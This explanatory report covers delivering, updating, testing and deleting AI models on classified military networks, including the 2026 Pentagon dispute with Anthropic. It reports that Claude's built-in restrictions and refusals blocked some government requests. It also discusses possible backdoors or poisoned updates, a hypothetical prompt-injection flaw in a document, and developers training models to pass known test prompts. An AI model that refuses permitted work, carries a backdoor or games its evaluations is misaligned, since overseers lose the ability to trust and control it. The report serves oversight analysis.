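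The drive normally can't go back to the low side afterwards. A Secret computer could have written anything to a writable drive connected to it, including data that doesn't appear in the file list, so security staff treat the drive as Secret even if the agent only copied files from it. Erasing the visible files doesn't change that, because a solid-state drive can keep old data in areas the computer can't reach. Some rules make an exception for media the high-side computer could only read, such as a closed disc.

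A programme that relies on drives thus needs a new one for nearly every delivery, or separate sets for each side of the boundary. The drives cost little compared with the computers that run the model. The larger concern is that every used drive in a safe still holds a complete copy of the version it delivered, as does every set of 171 discs. Staff who delete a model from the servers would have to find those copies too.

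### The move from CDs to a link at DISA

DISA's software developers had needed a way to reach Secret networks for several years before June 2025, when the AWS link gave them an alternative to burned CDs. AFCEA's *Making DevSecOps More Available*, a report on a panel of DISA engineers, traces the effort to about 2020. Much of the agency's command-and-control software ran on SIPRNet, but the Secret side had no Department-wide software factory (a shared set of tools for writing, testing and releasing code). DISA built one, later named Citadel, with separate environments at Impact Levels 5 and 6.

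Developers could then work on either side, but code written at Level 5 still had to cross to Level 6. Mohseni said the AWS link was faster than discs but gave no speed, so outsiders can't tell how much time it saves.

CDs were tolerable for source code, which may take up only a few megabytes, but they were never realistic for a large language model. A CD holds about 700 MB, so the 800 GB model would need 1,143 of them. If the link accepts weight files at a reasonable speed, it would help AI deliveries far more than ordinary software deliveries.

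The engineers on the AFCEA panel mostly complained about other delays. One said DISA had the tools and both environments but no staff to run them, so each programme had to hire its own. He also blamed change-approval paperwork, which can hold up a release long after the files are ready.

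## Updating a model that is already in use

Developers replace their best models every few months and patch the software around them more often, so a model on a classified network soon falls behind the public version. The amount of data that must cross onto the network to update it depends on which part has changed.

### Four kinds of update

A full replacement swaps all the weights for new ones. For the model in the earlier examples, that means sending another 800 GB each time.

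An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the serving software combines with the existing ones. It changes how the model behaves but leaves the original files as they were. A developer might use one to teach a model the format of a particular intelligence report.

Developers can also change the model's standing instructions or its safety classifiers. The instructions are text, so several thousand words take up only tens of kilobytes. Classifiers are larger. Meta's open-weight Llama Guard 3, for example, has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 GB at 2 bytes each.

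Patches to the serving software fix bugs and security flaws. The changed code may be only a few kilobytes, but operators often replace the whole package and the libraries it depends on, which together can be several gigabytes.

| Update | Example size | Time on a 1 Gb/s link |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement of the weights | 800 GB | 1.8 hours |
| Safety classifier | 16 GB | About 2 minutes |
| Complete serving software package | 10 GB | 80 seconds |
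| Adapter | 1.2 GB | 10 seconds |
| Standing instructions | 50 kB | Under a thousandth of a second |

A small update can have a large effect. One new line in the standing instructions could make a model refuse half of an analyst's questions. The effect of a new classifier depends on what it is allowed to do. A better version of Claude Gov's classifier, for example, would produce better risk scores but still wouldn't block anything.

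### How an adapter stays small

Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the most common type of adapter, called LoRA, in 2021. Suppose that W, one of a model's weight tables (also called matrices), has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, which makes 268,435,456 numbers. The adapter for it consists of two thin matrices, B with 16,384 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 16,384 columns. The model then uses

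W + BA

in place of W. The product BA is as large as W, but the developer only has to send B and A, which hold

2 × 16,384 × 16 = 524,288 numbers,

or about 0.2% as many as W. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. A higher rank allows more complicated changes and makes the file larger in proportion.

Llama 3.1 405B has this width. Rank-16 adapters for all the large matrices in its layers would hold about 620 million numbers in total and take up 1.2 GB, compared with 810 GB for the full model.

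An adapter this small can only make changes that follow a few patterns, because every row of BA is a mixture of the same 16 rows. That is often enough for a new format or a narrow task, but it is less suitable for teaching the model a lot of new material.

An adapter also works properly only with the exact weights it was made for. A developer that cannot see the high side may not know which version is installed there, so the adapter's signed manifest should include the hash of the weights it needs. A high-side program can then block a mismatched pair. If a guard has reordered the weights to destroy hidden data, the adapter won't work properly unless someone reorders the adapter to match.

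### Why full retraining leaves no small patch

Ordinary software is easy to patch because a change to one function leaves most of the program's files identical. An updater can send only the files that differ. When a developer retrains all of a model's weights, each step of training nudges a large share of them by tiny amounts. The difference between the versions,

D = W(new) − W(old),

is then another matrix of the same size, and it usually doesn't reduce to a few patterns as BA does. General-purpose compression programs also save little, because the last digits of the numbers look random. If the developer trained the new model from scratch, the old weights are no help at all, and a new design may not even have matrices of the same shape.

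Researchers have found ways to shrink the difference when the new version is a further-trained copy of the old one. In *BitDelta* (2024), James Liu, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues kept only the sign of each weight's change and one step size for each matrix. This takes about 1 bit per weight instead of 16, so the patch for an 800 GB model would be a little over 50 GB. They found little loss of quality in models of up to 70 billion parameters. But the rebuilt model only approximates the one the developer trained, so the developer would have to test and sign the rebuilt model.

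An exact patch may be possible after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good answers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) found that this training changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters and left the rest effectively unchanged. A patch could use one bit per parameter to mark which ones changed, followed by their new values. For 400 billion parameters, the marks would take up 50 GB and the new values 40 to 240 GB, for a total of 90 to 290 GB, or more if many of the "unchanged" parameters had moved slightly. The paper also found that the changes had nearly full rank, so a small adapter could not have reproduced them.

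Such patches help most on slow routes. A 50 GB patch fits on 11 DVDs, while the full model needs 171. On a 1 Gb/s link, the patch saves less than two hours.

Anthropic replaces its models for the Pentagon rather than patching them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that nobody can update Claude like conventional software, and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. This comes from Anthropic's own evidence about Claude, so it doesn't rule out other developers using adapters to update their models.

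When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in April 2026, it wrote instead that the department relied on Anthropic for "regular updates to Claude" (order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The two descriptions are compatible if each update is a whole new model. The D.C. Circuit also asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect a model or an update before or after delivery. The California ruling answers the question for the period after delivery. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. The weights can change only when someone installs a new delivery, so the government has a chance to test them first.

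### How the government tests a new version

According to the California ruling, cloud providers and the department test the security of each new Claude model and independently evaluate it before the department approves it for operational use. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with human responses and with model baselines, presumably the results of earlier models.

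Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to the department's feedback and requests. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) calls the process "rigorous and multilayered", but Anthropic had an interest in describing it that way because it was arguing that it could not make a harmful change without the government detecting it. Neither document gives the number of prompts, the pass mark or how long the tests take.

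Evaluators need prompts from real work. In 2025, for example, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their requests. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Claude Gov is trained separately for classified material, which the commercial version may refuse to handle. A good result on the public model is therefore weak evidence of how the government version will treat a classified document, so evaluators have to test the version they intend to run.

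Small differences between versions are hard to measure. Suppose the old model answers 90% of 1,000 test prompts correctly and the new one answers 91% of a different 1,000. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves it, is

√(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.91 × 0.09/1,000) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. The apparent gain of one point could easily be luck. Giving both models the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because neither can then benefit from an easier set. Rare failures need far more prompts. If a model makes no dangerous mistake in 1,000 attempts, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000.

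Tests also don't cover how people adapt to the new model. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, studies the tendency to trust machines too much. She told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that she worried about this during the change from Claude to another model. Users who know where Claude goes wrong may keep checking for its mistakes while the replacement makes different ones. A new version of the same model would probably cause less trouble, but a better average score doesn't guarantee fewer errors in the first few weeks.

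The Pentagon said it feared hidden biases and backdoors. Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained in the record why testing before deployment would miss them. Ordinary tests can miss a dormant backdoor in any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

### Adding up the delay

If each step has to finish before the next one starts, the time from delivery to use is

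total delay = transfer + inspection + review + testing + approval.

Transfer is the time the update spends on the links, and inspection is the time it spends in the guard's filters. Review is the time staff take to read the change request and decide which tests the new version needs. Testing is the time spent evaluating the new version's behaviour, and approval is the wait for an authorizing official to accept the risk.

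The table applies this to the 800 GB model. The guard holds the whole file at each stage, as in the slower of the earlier examples. The times for review, testing and approval are assumptions meant to represent a fairly quick process.

| Step | With 1 Gb/s links | With 10 Gb/s links |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 3.6 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Inspection | 3.3 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Review | 2 days | 2 days |
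| Testing | 14 days | 14 days |
| Approval | 14 days | 14 days |
| **Total** | **30 days 7 hours** | **30 days 4 hours** |

Making the links ten times faster would save about three hours, or less than half a percent of the total time. Finishing the tests in one week instead of two would save 23%. A small update such as an adapter can be transferred in seconds, but this doesn't help much if it needs the same tests. An adapter can change the model's answers on any subject, so a cautious official might still ask for the full two weeks of testing.

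The steps can overlap. Evaluators could test an unclassified copy while other staff review the paperwork, leaving only the tests with classified prompts until after the transfer. Those tests need specialised chips on the classified network, and these may be in short supply. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that the department lacked computing capacity (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

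A failed test lengthens the delay. If each version has a one-in-five chance of failing, and the failure appears only at the end of the 30 days, an update needs an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 deliveries. The average delay is then about 38 days, plus the time the developer takes to correct the model.

Users also have to wait for the next release. If a developer releases a model every 60 days and each one takes 30 days to approve, the model on the classified network was released between 30 and 90 days ago. On average it is 60 days old, even though every approval finishes on time.

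### From public release to classified use

The first language models took much longer than 30 days to reach classified networks. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. Microsoft put it on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies in May 2024, about 14 months later, and the agencies still had to accredit the service.

On November 7, 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced that the Claude 3 and 3.5 models were available to defense and intelligence agencies in Palantir's Impact Level 6 environment. Anthropic had released the first Claude 3 models about eight months earlier, on March 4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about four and a half months earlier, on June 20. The shorter gap doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was approved faster, because both models were covered by the same announcement. Both gaps also include the time spent setting up a new service, which later versions could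 reuse.

Adding a model can take a long time even on an unclassified network. In December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil. OpenAI later expected a launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT reached the portal on August 31, almost nine months after the announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes at least part of that time to "months of security testing". Contract talks may also account for some of it.

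In late February 2026, people familiar with the dispute estimated that the military would need three months or longer to replace Claude with a comparable tool on classified networks. Some thought it could take twelve months or more. Their reasons, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, were that operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the model, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the replacement behaved as expected.

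The later dates suggest that the three-month figure was optimistic:

- On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by September 1.
- On March 17, Stanley said it would take more than a month just to begin the move away from the Anthropic tools then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
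- In early June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).
- On September 10, with about 90% of the classified work moved, Emil Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Maven had moved "months ago".
- On October 20, Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude more than a month after Hegseth's deadline.

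The whole change therefore took at least seven months, although Maven's users had a replacement well before that. Copying the new weights can't have taken much of that time. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Clearing the security reviews and rebuilding the tools that depended on Claude were harder. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

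Switching to a new supplier's model is harder than updating a model from the same supplier. An official told Defense One that Claude had been the easiest model to deploy on the Amazon cloud that hosts much of the Pentagon's work, while its rivals had been developed on other companies' clouds and chips. A new Claude model could have used the serving software, contracts and connections already in place. Seven months is therefore a poor estimate for a routine update, and no comparable dates are public for one version of Claude Gov replacing another.

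### Attempts to shorten approval

In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the Department of War's chief digital and AI office to arrange deliveries so that the latest models reach users within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). He also made the ability to meet this schedule a primary criterion for future purchases. The target covers the whole military, including classified networks, since he promised leading models to personnel "at all classification levels" in the same memo.

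The process in the table would miss the target by seven hours. It would miss the target by more if the developer had to train a special government version first, because the 30 days start at the public release.

One of the memo's time-saving measures is reciprocity, in which one organization accepts another's authorization instead of repeating the assessment. If the Army has already approved a model and its serving software, the Navy might only need to check how its own network differs. Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Much of the process for approving guards and connections is departmental policy, so the board could in principle waive it. The board may not be able to waive rules from the White House or the Director of National Intelligence.

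Hegseth told officials in the memo that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning a model that doesn't fully behave as its makers intend. An official following this instruction could approve a new version after shorter tests. That would shorten the longest part of the delay, but it would also weaken the main check on a file whose contents no guard can interpret.

Normally, an official approves a system once, and a major change requires a new decision. A Pentagon memo of February 2022 allows continuous authorization, in which an official instead approves a team's way of making changes. The team has to monitor its security controls continuously, actively defend the system against attacks, and build its software through an approved, largely automated process. A patch that passes the agreed tests can then go into use without another approval.

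Continuous authorization suits patches to the serving software, where a test can establish that a flaw is gone and the other functions still work. New weights are harder to approve this way because they can change any answer the model gives. An official could agree in advance on a set of prompts and minimum scores, and let any version that reaches those scores go live. But this would miss problems the prompts don't test for, and a developer that knew the prompts could train its model to pass. The connection between the two networks also still needs separate approval.

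It is too early to say whether these measures work. ChatGPT's slow arrival on GenAI.mil came after Hegseth's memo, but it was a first delivery, not an update. Vincent quotes Michael as saying in September that Maven users liked "the newer versions" of ChatGPT. This hints that updates do reach the classified side, but Michael gave no version numbers or dates. Later that month another official, James Mazol, said the department would extend frontier models to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes, which have even tighter restrictions. Each extension adds a boundary that later updates must cross.

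### When a fix is urgent

Suppose a developer discovers that a phrase hidden in a document can make its model ignore the user and follow the document's instructions. The classified version has the same weakness. The developer can phone or e-mail the operator at once, because the warning is unclassified and travels in the permitted direction. The operator then decides what to do.

Operators can stop a model within minutes by shutting down the serving software or blocking users' access, without moving any files onto the classified network. Anthropic has no way to shut down Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon would not want it to have one. Michael told reporters in February that he could not accept the risk of a model that stopped working in the middle of a mission. An operator may hesitate for the same reason, so a developer's warning doesn't guarantee that anyone will turn the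 model off.

Restricting the model is less disruptive. A high-side administrator can change the settings to stop it from opening documents from outside sources, prevent it from acting on what it reads, or limit it to a few users. The administrator could also add a warning to the standing instructions, but this is a weak remedy for a flaw that makes the model ignore instructions.

A new safety classifier that recognizes the attack offers better protection, but only if the system allows a classifier to intervene. At 16 GB, it can be moved onto the classified network quickly. Its tests can be narrower than those for new weights, since evaluators mainly need to know which attacks it catches and how many harmless documents it blocks. OpenAI's arrangement may allow faster classifier updates than Anthropic's did, because OpenAI says it operates its own safety software and has cleared staff involved.

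When a classified network has models from several developers, users can switch from one to another. Michael called the Pentagon's earlier dependence on a single model a mistake, mainly because that model might fall behind its competitors. A second supplier also makes it easier to turn off a faulty model. But the tools built around the first model must work with the second, and users need to know the second model's weaknesses.

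The operator could also return to an earlier version. That version has already crossed the boundary and passed its tests, so the change may take less than an hour if the old weights are still on a high-side server. The operator also has to restore the matching settings, adapters and serving software, and put the old version back on the list of models the system may run. The earlier version may well share the flaw if the developer trained both in similar ways, so the operator has to check for it. Any problems the newer version fixed will return.

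None of these steps repairs the model itself. To do that, the developer has to retrain it and send new weights or an adapter, and the government has to test the result. Skipping the tests would be risky, because training that removes one weakness can create another. The emergency approval for connections between networks does not cover the behaviour of a new model. If the routine process takes 30 days, halving it would still leave users with a restricted or older model for about two weeks.

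The earlier version is available during that time only if the operator kept a copy. Deleting the old weights as soon as the replacement is running removes the fastest way to reverse the update, so the operator has a good reason to keep them for at least a trial period.

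## Removing the old version on the classified side

Once a new version has been shown to work, the operator may no longer need the old one. An official who then reports that the old model is gone could mean that someone changed a setting, melted the drive, or did something in between.

### Five meanings of "removed"

The steps usually happen in this order, and an operator can stop after any of them:

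1. Administrators switch users to another model.
2. They unload the old model from memory by shutting down its serving software.
3. They delete its files from the model store, the server from which other machines install models.
4. They find and delete the other copies, which may be in caches (local copies kept for speed), in backups or on other classified networks.
5. They sanitize the storage, so that nobody can recover the data.

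The early steps are easy to reverse. After the system switches to the new version, the old model may still be running, and changing one setting brings it back into use. Unloading the old model removes it from memory but leaves its files on disk. A machine that reads its disk at 5 GB per second can reload the 800 GB model in under three minutes. Taking the old version off the list of models the system may run would block this but would not erase the files.

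Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that tells the computer where the data is. The data stays on the disk until something overwrites it, which may take days on a busy server or years on a drive in a cupboard. Until then, recovery software may be able to restore the file.

The steps an operator needs to take depend on why they are removing the old version. If it gives unsafe answers, unloading it and blocking it from running may be enough. A developer worried about theft of its weights also needs the last two steps.

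### How one delivery becomes 27 copies

Suppose an operator receives the 800 GB model on a Secret network, runs it on eight machines, and later carries it on a drive to a Top Secret network. The numbers below are invented, but none is unusual for a large computer system.

| Location | Copies | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival folder on the Secret network | 1 | 800 GB | 800 GB |
| Model store and its mirror at a second site | 2 | 800 GB | 1,600 GB |
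| Local disks of eight serving machines | 8 | 800 GB | 6,400 GB |
| Four weekly backups of the model store | 4 | 800 GB | 3,200 GB |
| Evaluators' test machine | 1 | 800 GB | 800 GB |
| Drive used for the trip to the Top Secret network | 1 | 800 GB | 800 GB |
| Model store and four serving machines on the Top Secret network | 5 | 800 GB | 4,000 GB |
| Compressed version on three smaller machines | 3 | 200 GB | 600 GB |
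| Version with an adapter merged in, on two machines | 2 | 800 GB | 1,600 GB |
| **Total** | **27** | | **19,800 GB** |

The copies take up about 25 times as much space as the delivery. The table leaves out copies on the low side and any temporary files on the guard or diode.

Deleting the model from the Secret network's model store removes one copy, or two if the mirror automatically copies deletions. An administrator could find more by searching the Secret network's disks for files whose hashes match the developer's originals. That search would find the 12 copies in the arrival folder, the model store, its mirror, the eight serving machines and the test machine. It would miss the four backups, because backup programs usually pack files into archives. It would also miss the copy on the drive, which is in a safe, and the five Top Secret copies, which are on a network the search can't reach.

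The search would also miss the five derived copies, because their bytes differ from the developer's. Staff made the compressed version by rounding each parameter to fit in half a byte. They made the merged version by adding an adapter's changes to the original weight tables and saving the result as a new full-size model. Both versions still contain most of what the developer spent its money on. To find derived copies, the operator needs a log of who made each version and from which files, because a hash doesn't show that two models are related.

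Derived versions can also change who has a claim on the files. If staff trained the adapter on classified reports, the merged model might be able to reproduce parts of them, so the government could not return it to the developer. A smaller model that staff trained on the old model's answers is harder to categorize because it contains none of the developer's weights. The contract determines whether staff must delete it too.

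### Clear, purge and destroy

Sanitization makes data infeasible to recover with a given level of effort, so the right method depends on who might try to recover it. The standard US guide is NIST's Special Publication 800-88, whose current edition dates from September 2025. The July draft of that edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), describes three methods.

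| Method | How it works | What it protects against | Can the drive be reused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every location a user can reach, or resets the device | Simple recovery through the drive's normal connection | Yes |
| Purge | Uses the drive's own erase commands, destroys the encryption key, or applies a strong magnet to a magnetic disk | Recovery in an advanced laboratory | Often |
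| Destroy | Burns, melts or breaks up the drive | Recovery in an advanced laboratory | No |

Clearing works poorly on solid-state drives, which large servers commonly use, because it misses areas the computer can't reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, only 900 GB of which the user can reach. If that drive held the 800 GB model, overwriting everything the user can reach could leave up to 124 GB of old data, or about 15% of the model. Nobody could run that fragment as a model, but an entire adapter or safety classifier would fit in that space.

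Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend purging or destroying the drive. Operators used to overwrite hard drives as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because repeated overwriting adds very little protection.

A drive's built-in erase commands can reach the hidden areas, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer programmed them correctly. Magnets can't erase solid-state drives, which don't store data magnetically. Physical destruction can also fail. A bullet hole leaves part of a drive readable, and modern drives store data so densely that Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverizing for all but the least sensitive data.

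Special Publication 800-88 binds operators of national security systems, which include classified military networks, only if the officials responsible for those systems adopt it. The final edition also leaves most technical details to other documents. NIST's announcement of that edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), directs organizations to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, NSA specifications, or another standard they have approved. The NSA has traditionally relied on physical destruction for solid-state drives that held classified data.

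These rules mainly cover storage that an organization is about to discard, reuse or let out of its control. An operator that replaces one model with another on the same drive, in the same guarded room, may not have to sanitize anything at that point. The old weights could remain recoverable until the drive wears out.

The drive's erase commands normally apply to the whole device, so an operator that wanted to sanitize earlier would first have to move the new model and anything else stored there to another drive. Sanitizing only part of a drive is possible, but Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer sanitizing the whole device because sensitive data may have spread outside the chosen area.

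### Erasing a model by destroying its key

If a system encrypts the model before storing it, the operator can make the stored file unreadable by destroying the key, a method called cryptographic erase. The encrypted file remains in storage, but an attacker guessing a 256-bit key would face about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

Destroying an encryption key typically takes a fraction of a second, while overwriting a drive with 7 TB of usable space at 430 MB per second takes about four and a half hours. Destroying the key may also be the only practical way to purge data from cloud storage, because the customer has no direct access to the physical drives. This is likely to be the situation for military users, who reach many of their models through a cloud provider.

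Key destruction works if the following conditions hold:

- The system encrypted the data before it first reached the storage.
- The encryption is strong, and an accredited laboratory has tested the module that performs it.
- The operator knows where the key is stored and can sanitize that location.
- No other copy of the key survives.

Many systems encrypt the data key with a second key, called a wrapping key. Destroying the wrapping key is then enough, as long as nobody has kept an unwrapped copy of the data key.

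The method fails if someone turned on encryption only after storing the model, because unencrypted remnants may still be on the drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against using it when nobody knows whether this happened. Whole-disk encryption software needs particular care because it often leaves keys in ordinary files or other places that programs can read.

Backup keys are probably the most common obstacle to erasing an old model by destroying its encryption key. A careful administrator keeps a spare because losing the only key would make the data unreadable, but anyone who later finds the spare can read the old model again. Chandramouli and Hibbard say an organization should not rely on key destruction when spare keys exist unless it is highly confident about how and where it kept them. According to NIST, the final edition clarifies when an organization may rely on keys managed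 outside the storage device.

In the example inventory, suppose the operator gave this version of the model its own key and used it to encrypt the copies in the model store, the mirror and the backups. Destroying the key would erase 6 of the 27 copies at once, including the backups that the hash search missed. If the eight serving machines on the Secret network also kept their files encrypted with that key and decrypted them only in memory, the number would rise to 14. The operator would have to unload the model first, because a running copy is already decrypted. The derived versions would survive unless whoever made them had encrypted them with the same key.

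Encrypting each version with its own key also lets the operator remove the old model without wiping a shared drive, so the new model stays readable. But the operator has to set up this encryption before the first file arrives.

### Why an operator may keep a copy

The most immediate reason to keep an old version is to be able to go back to it. Suppose a new version goes into use every 60 days and the operator keeps the previous one as a fallback. Each version then spends 60 days in use and another 60 in reserve. If the developer asked three months after a version went into use whether it was gone, the correct answer would be no, even though nobody had used it for a month.

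Investigators may also want the old weights. If an analyst relied on a model's answer that turned out to be badly wrong, investigators could put the same question to the same version, with its original settings, and see whether it repeats the mistake. Logs of the original prompts and answers may be enough for many inquiries, but they can't show how the model would have answered a slightly different question.

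Lawsuits are another reason to keep an old version, since parties to a US lawsuit generally have to preserve relevant evidence. The Pentagon raised the possibility of hidden backdoors in Anthropic's models, so the copies of Claude on its networks could plausibly have counted as evidence. This is uncertain, because much of the case concerned the government's motives and procedures.

Records law could also delay deletion. Under the Federal Records Act, agencies may destroy federal records only through set procedures. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore strongly advise system owners to consult records officials before sanitizing storage. The law covers information that documents an agency's decisions and activities, so it probably applies to many prompts, answers and test results. Weights bought from a supplier look more like ordinary software, but a version that the agency trained on its own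 reports is a harder case.

An agency can often meet these needs without leaving the model on its servers. It could export the logs, keep one encrypted copy of the weights offline, and give the key to an official who doesn't run the system. When the retention period ends, destroying every copy of the key would erase the archived model. Until then, the official could truthfully tell users that the agency had removed the model from its servers, but not tell the developer that every copy was gone.

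### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The one large public case is the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses. Hegseth's initial order, posted on February 27, gave Anthropic six months to hand over its AI services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The chief information officer's memo then set a limit of 180 days. Court papers date the memo either March 5 or March 6, so the deadline was September 1 or 2.

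Michael predicted minimal disruption because the department was already adopting other AI systems, the news site MeriTalk reported. The source close to Palantir who called swapping models simple meant only installing a replacement. Staff also had to remove each integration (a connection between Claude and another program) piece by piece, according to Scientific American. Kahn, the former Pentagon official, said Claude sat on top of existing software and appeared only in certain tightly controlled places. Still, the heaviest users had built customized ways of working with it.

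Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they considered Anthropic's tools better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give them up, according to ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. Such reluctance could slow the later steps, since an administrator who hopes a ban will be lifted has little reason to delete the old version quickly.

Michael estimated on September 10, about a week after the deadline, that about 90% of the work had moved. The rest had apparently moved by October 20, when the Spanish news site Qué! reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and that nobody had explained the delay. The report is weaker evidence than a statement from the department would be.

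The California injunction of March 26 did not cancel the deadline, because it did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude and suspended only one of the two supply-chain designations. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors. In its August judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also called it undisputed that the Pentagon could select its own AI vendor. The Pentagon could therefore continue the removal as an ordinary purchasing decision, whatever happened to the designations.

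Pentagon officials showed no sign of stopping. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist a week after the August judgment. According to Vincent, Michael told an audience on September 10 that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because the D.C. Circuit had not suspended the second designation. The injunction may have made some offices hesitate, but there is no good evidence that it caused the missed deadline.

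Michael's 90% figure measures work that had moved to other models, and he didn't explain how the department calculated it. Suppose ten programs share one copy of Claude in a model store. When nine of them have switched to ChatGPT, the transition is 90% complete, but the administrators can't delete any of Claude's files because the tenth program still needs them. After the tenth has switched, the transition is 100% complete, but every file may still be in the store. The October report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude doesn't establish that the files were deleted either.

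Deletion would also have involved defense contractors. The California court noted that they supply the government with products that include Claude or were built with its help. A contractor that replaced Claude in a product could still have old installation packages containing settings or adapters made for Claude. Code that Claude wrote contains none of the model's weights and would keep working after every copy of Claude was gone.

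Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems if it preferred another supplier. Anthropic could not see those systems, but it could have supplied a list of every file it had delivered, with hashes. Administrators could have used that list to find unchanged copies, but they would have needed their own records to trace backups and derived versions.

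## What confirmation of removal can reach the developer

Whether administrators had deleted every copy of Claude on the day the Pentagon stopped using it or kept them all, nothing on Anthropic's own computers would have changed. Unless a developer builds its files to stop working by themselves, it can learn of their removal only from someone on the classified side.

### What Anthropic can see

The fullest public account of what a developer can see after delivery is the August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Anthropic has no access to deployed models or to Claude Gov's risk scores, and it can't view the prompts that Pentagon users send. Even a count of prompts would have helped, because Anthropic could have watched it drop to zero. As it is, the company can't tell whether a model is in daily use, has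 gone unused for months, or no longer exists.

Much of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The government didn't contradict the declaration, and its lawyers relied on it when describing how the Pentagon tests new models.

Anthropic has sometimes heard from people about how its models were used. One of its executives asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that named the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then gave this questioning as one of his reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company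 did not object to the use. A developer might now hesitate to ask even the more routine question of whether an old version is gone.

### From a kill switch to the next version

The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic had far more control than this. In a memo of March 2, Michael wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat operations. On March 17 he told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter the model or shut it off. If he had been right, the company would have had some connection into the classified network, and might have been able to use it to check for old versions.

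In the next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. In April, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no visibility into its deployed models and no kill switch, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Government lawyers later wrote in California that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a new version before delivering it. Anthropic said in its final brief in Washington that the department had "abandoned" part of its argument, according to MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says*.

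The law firm Jones Walker thought the technical case for the Washington designation would fail if the D.C. Circuit accepted the California finding on access. But at the hearing on May 19, the judges were more interested in future versions. Judge Gregory Katsas put the real-time kill switch aside and raised the model's unpredictability, and the government's lawyer stressed trust and the prospect of "new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

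Katsas wrote the September 25 majority opinion, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists among the case's documents. He noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Anthropic had argued that it has no back door or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

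That answer concerns models that Anthropic has yet to deliver, whose behavior it can still influence. It doesn't suggest that the company can look inside a network where an older model is running, and Anthropic may not know whether the previous version of Claude is still stored on a disk.

### OpenAI's closer position

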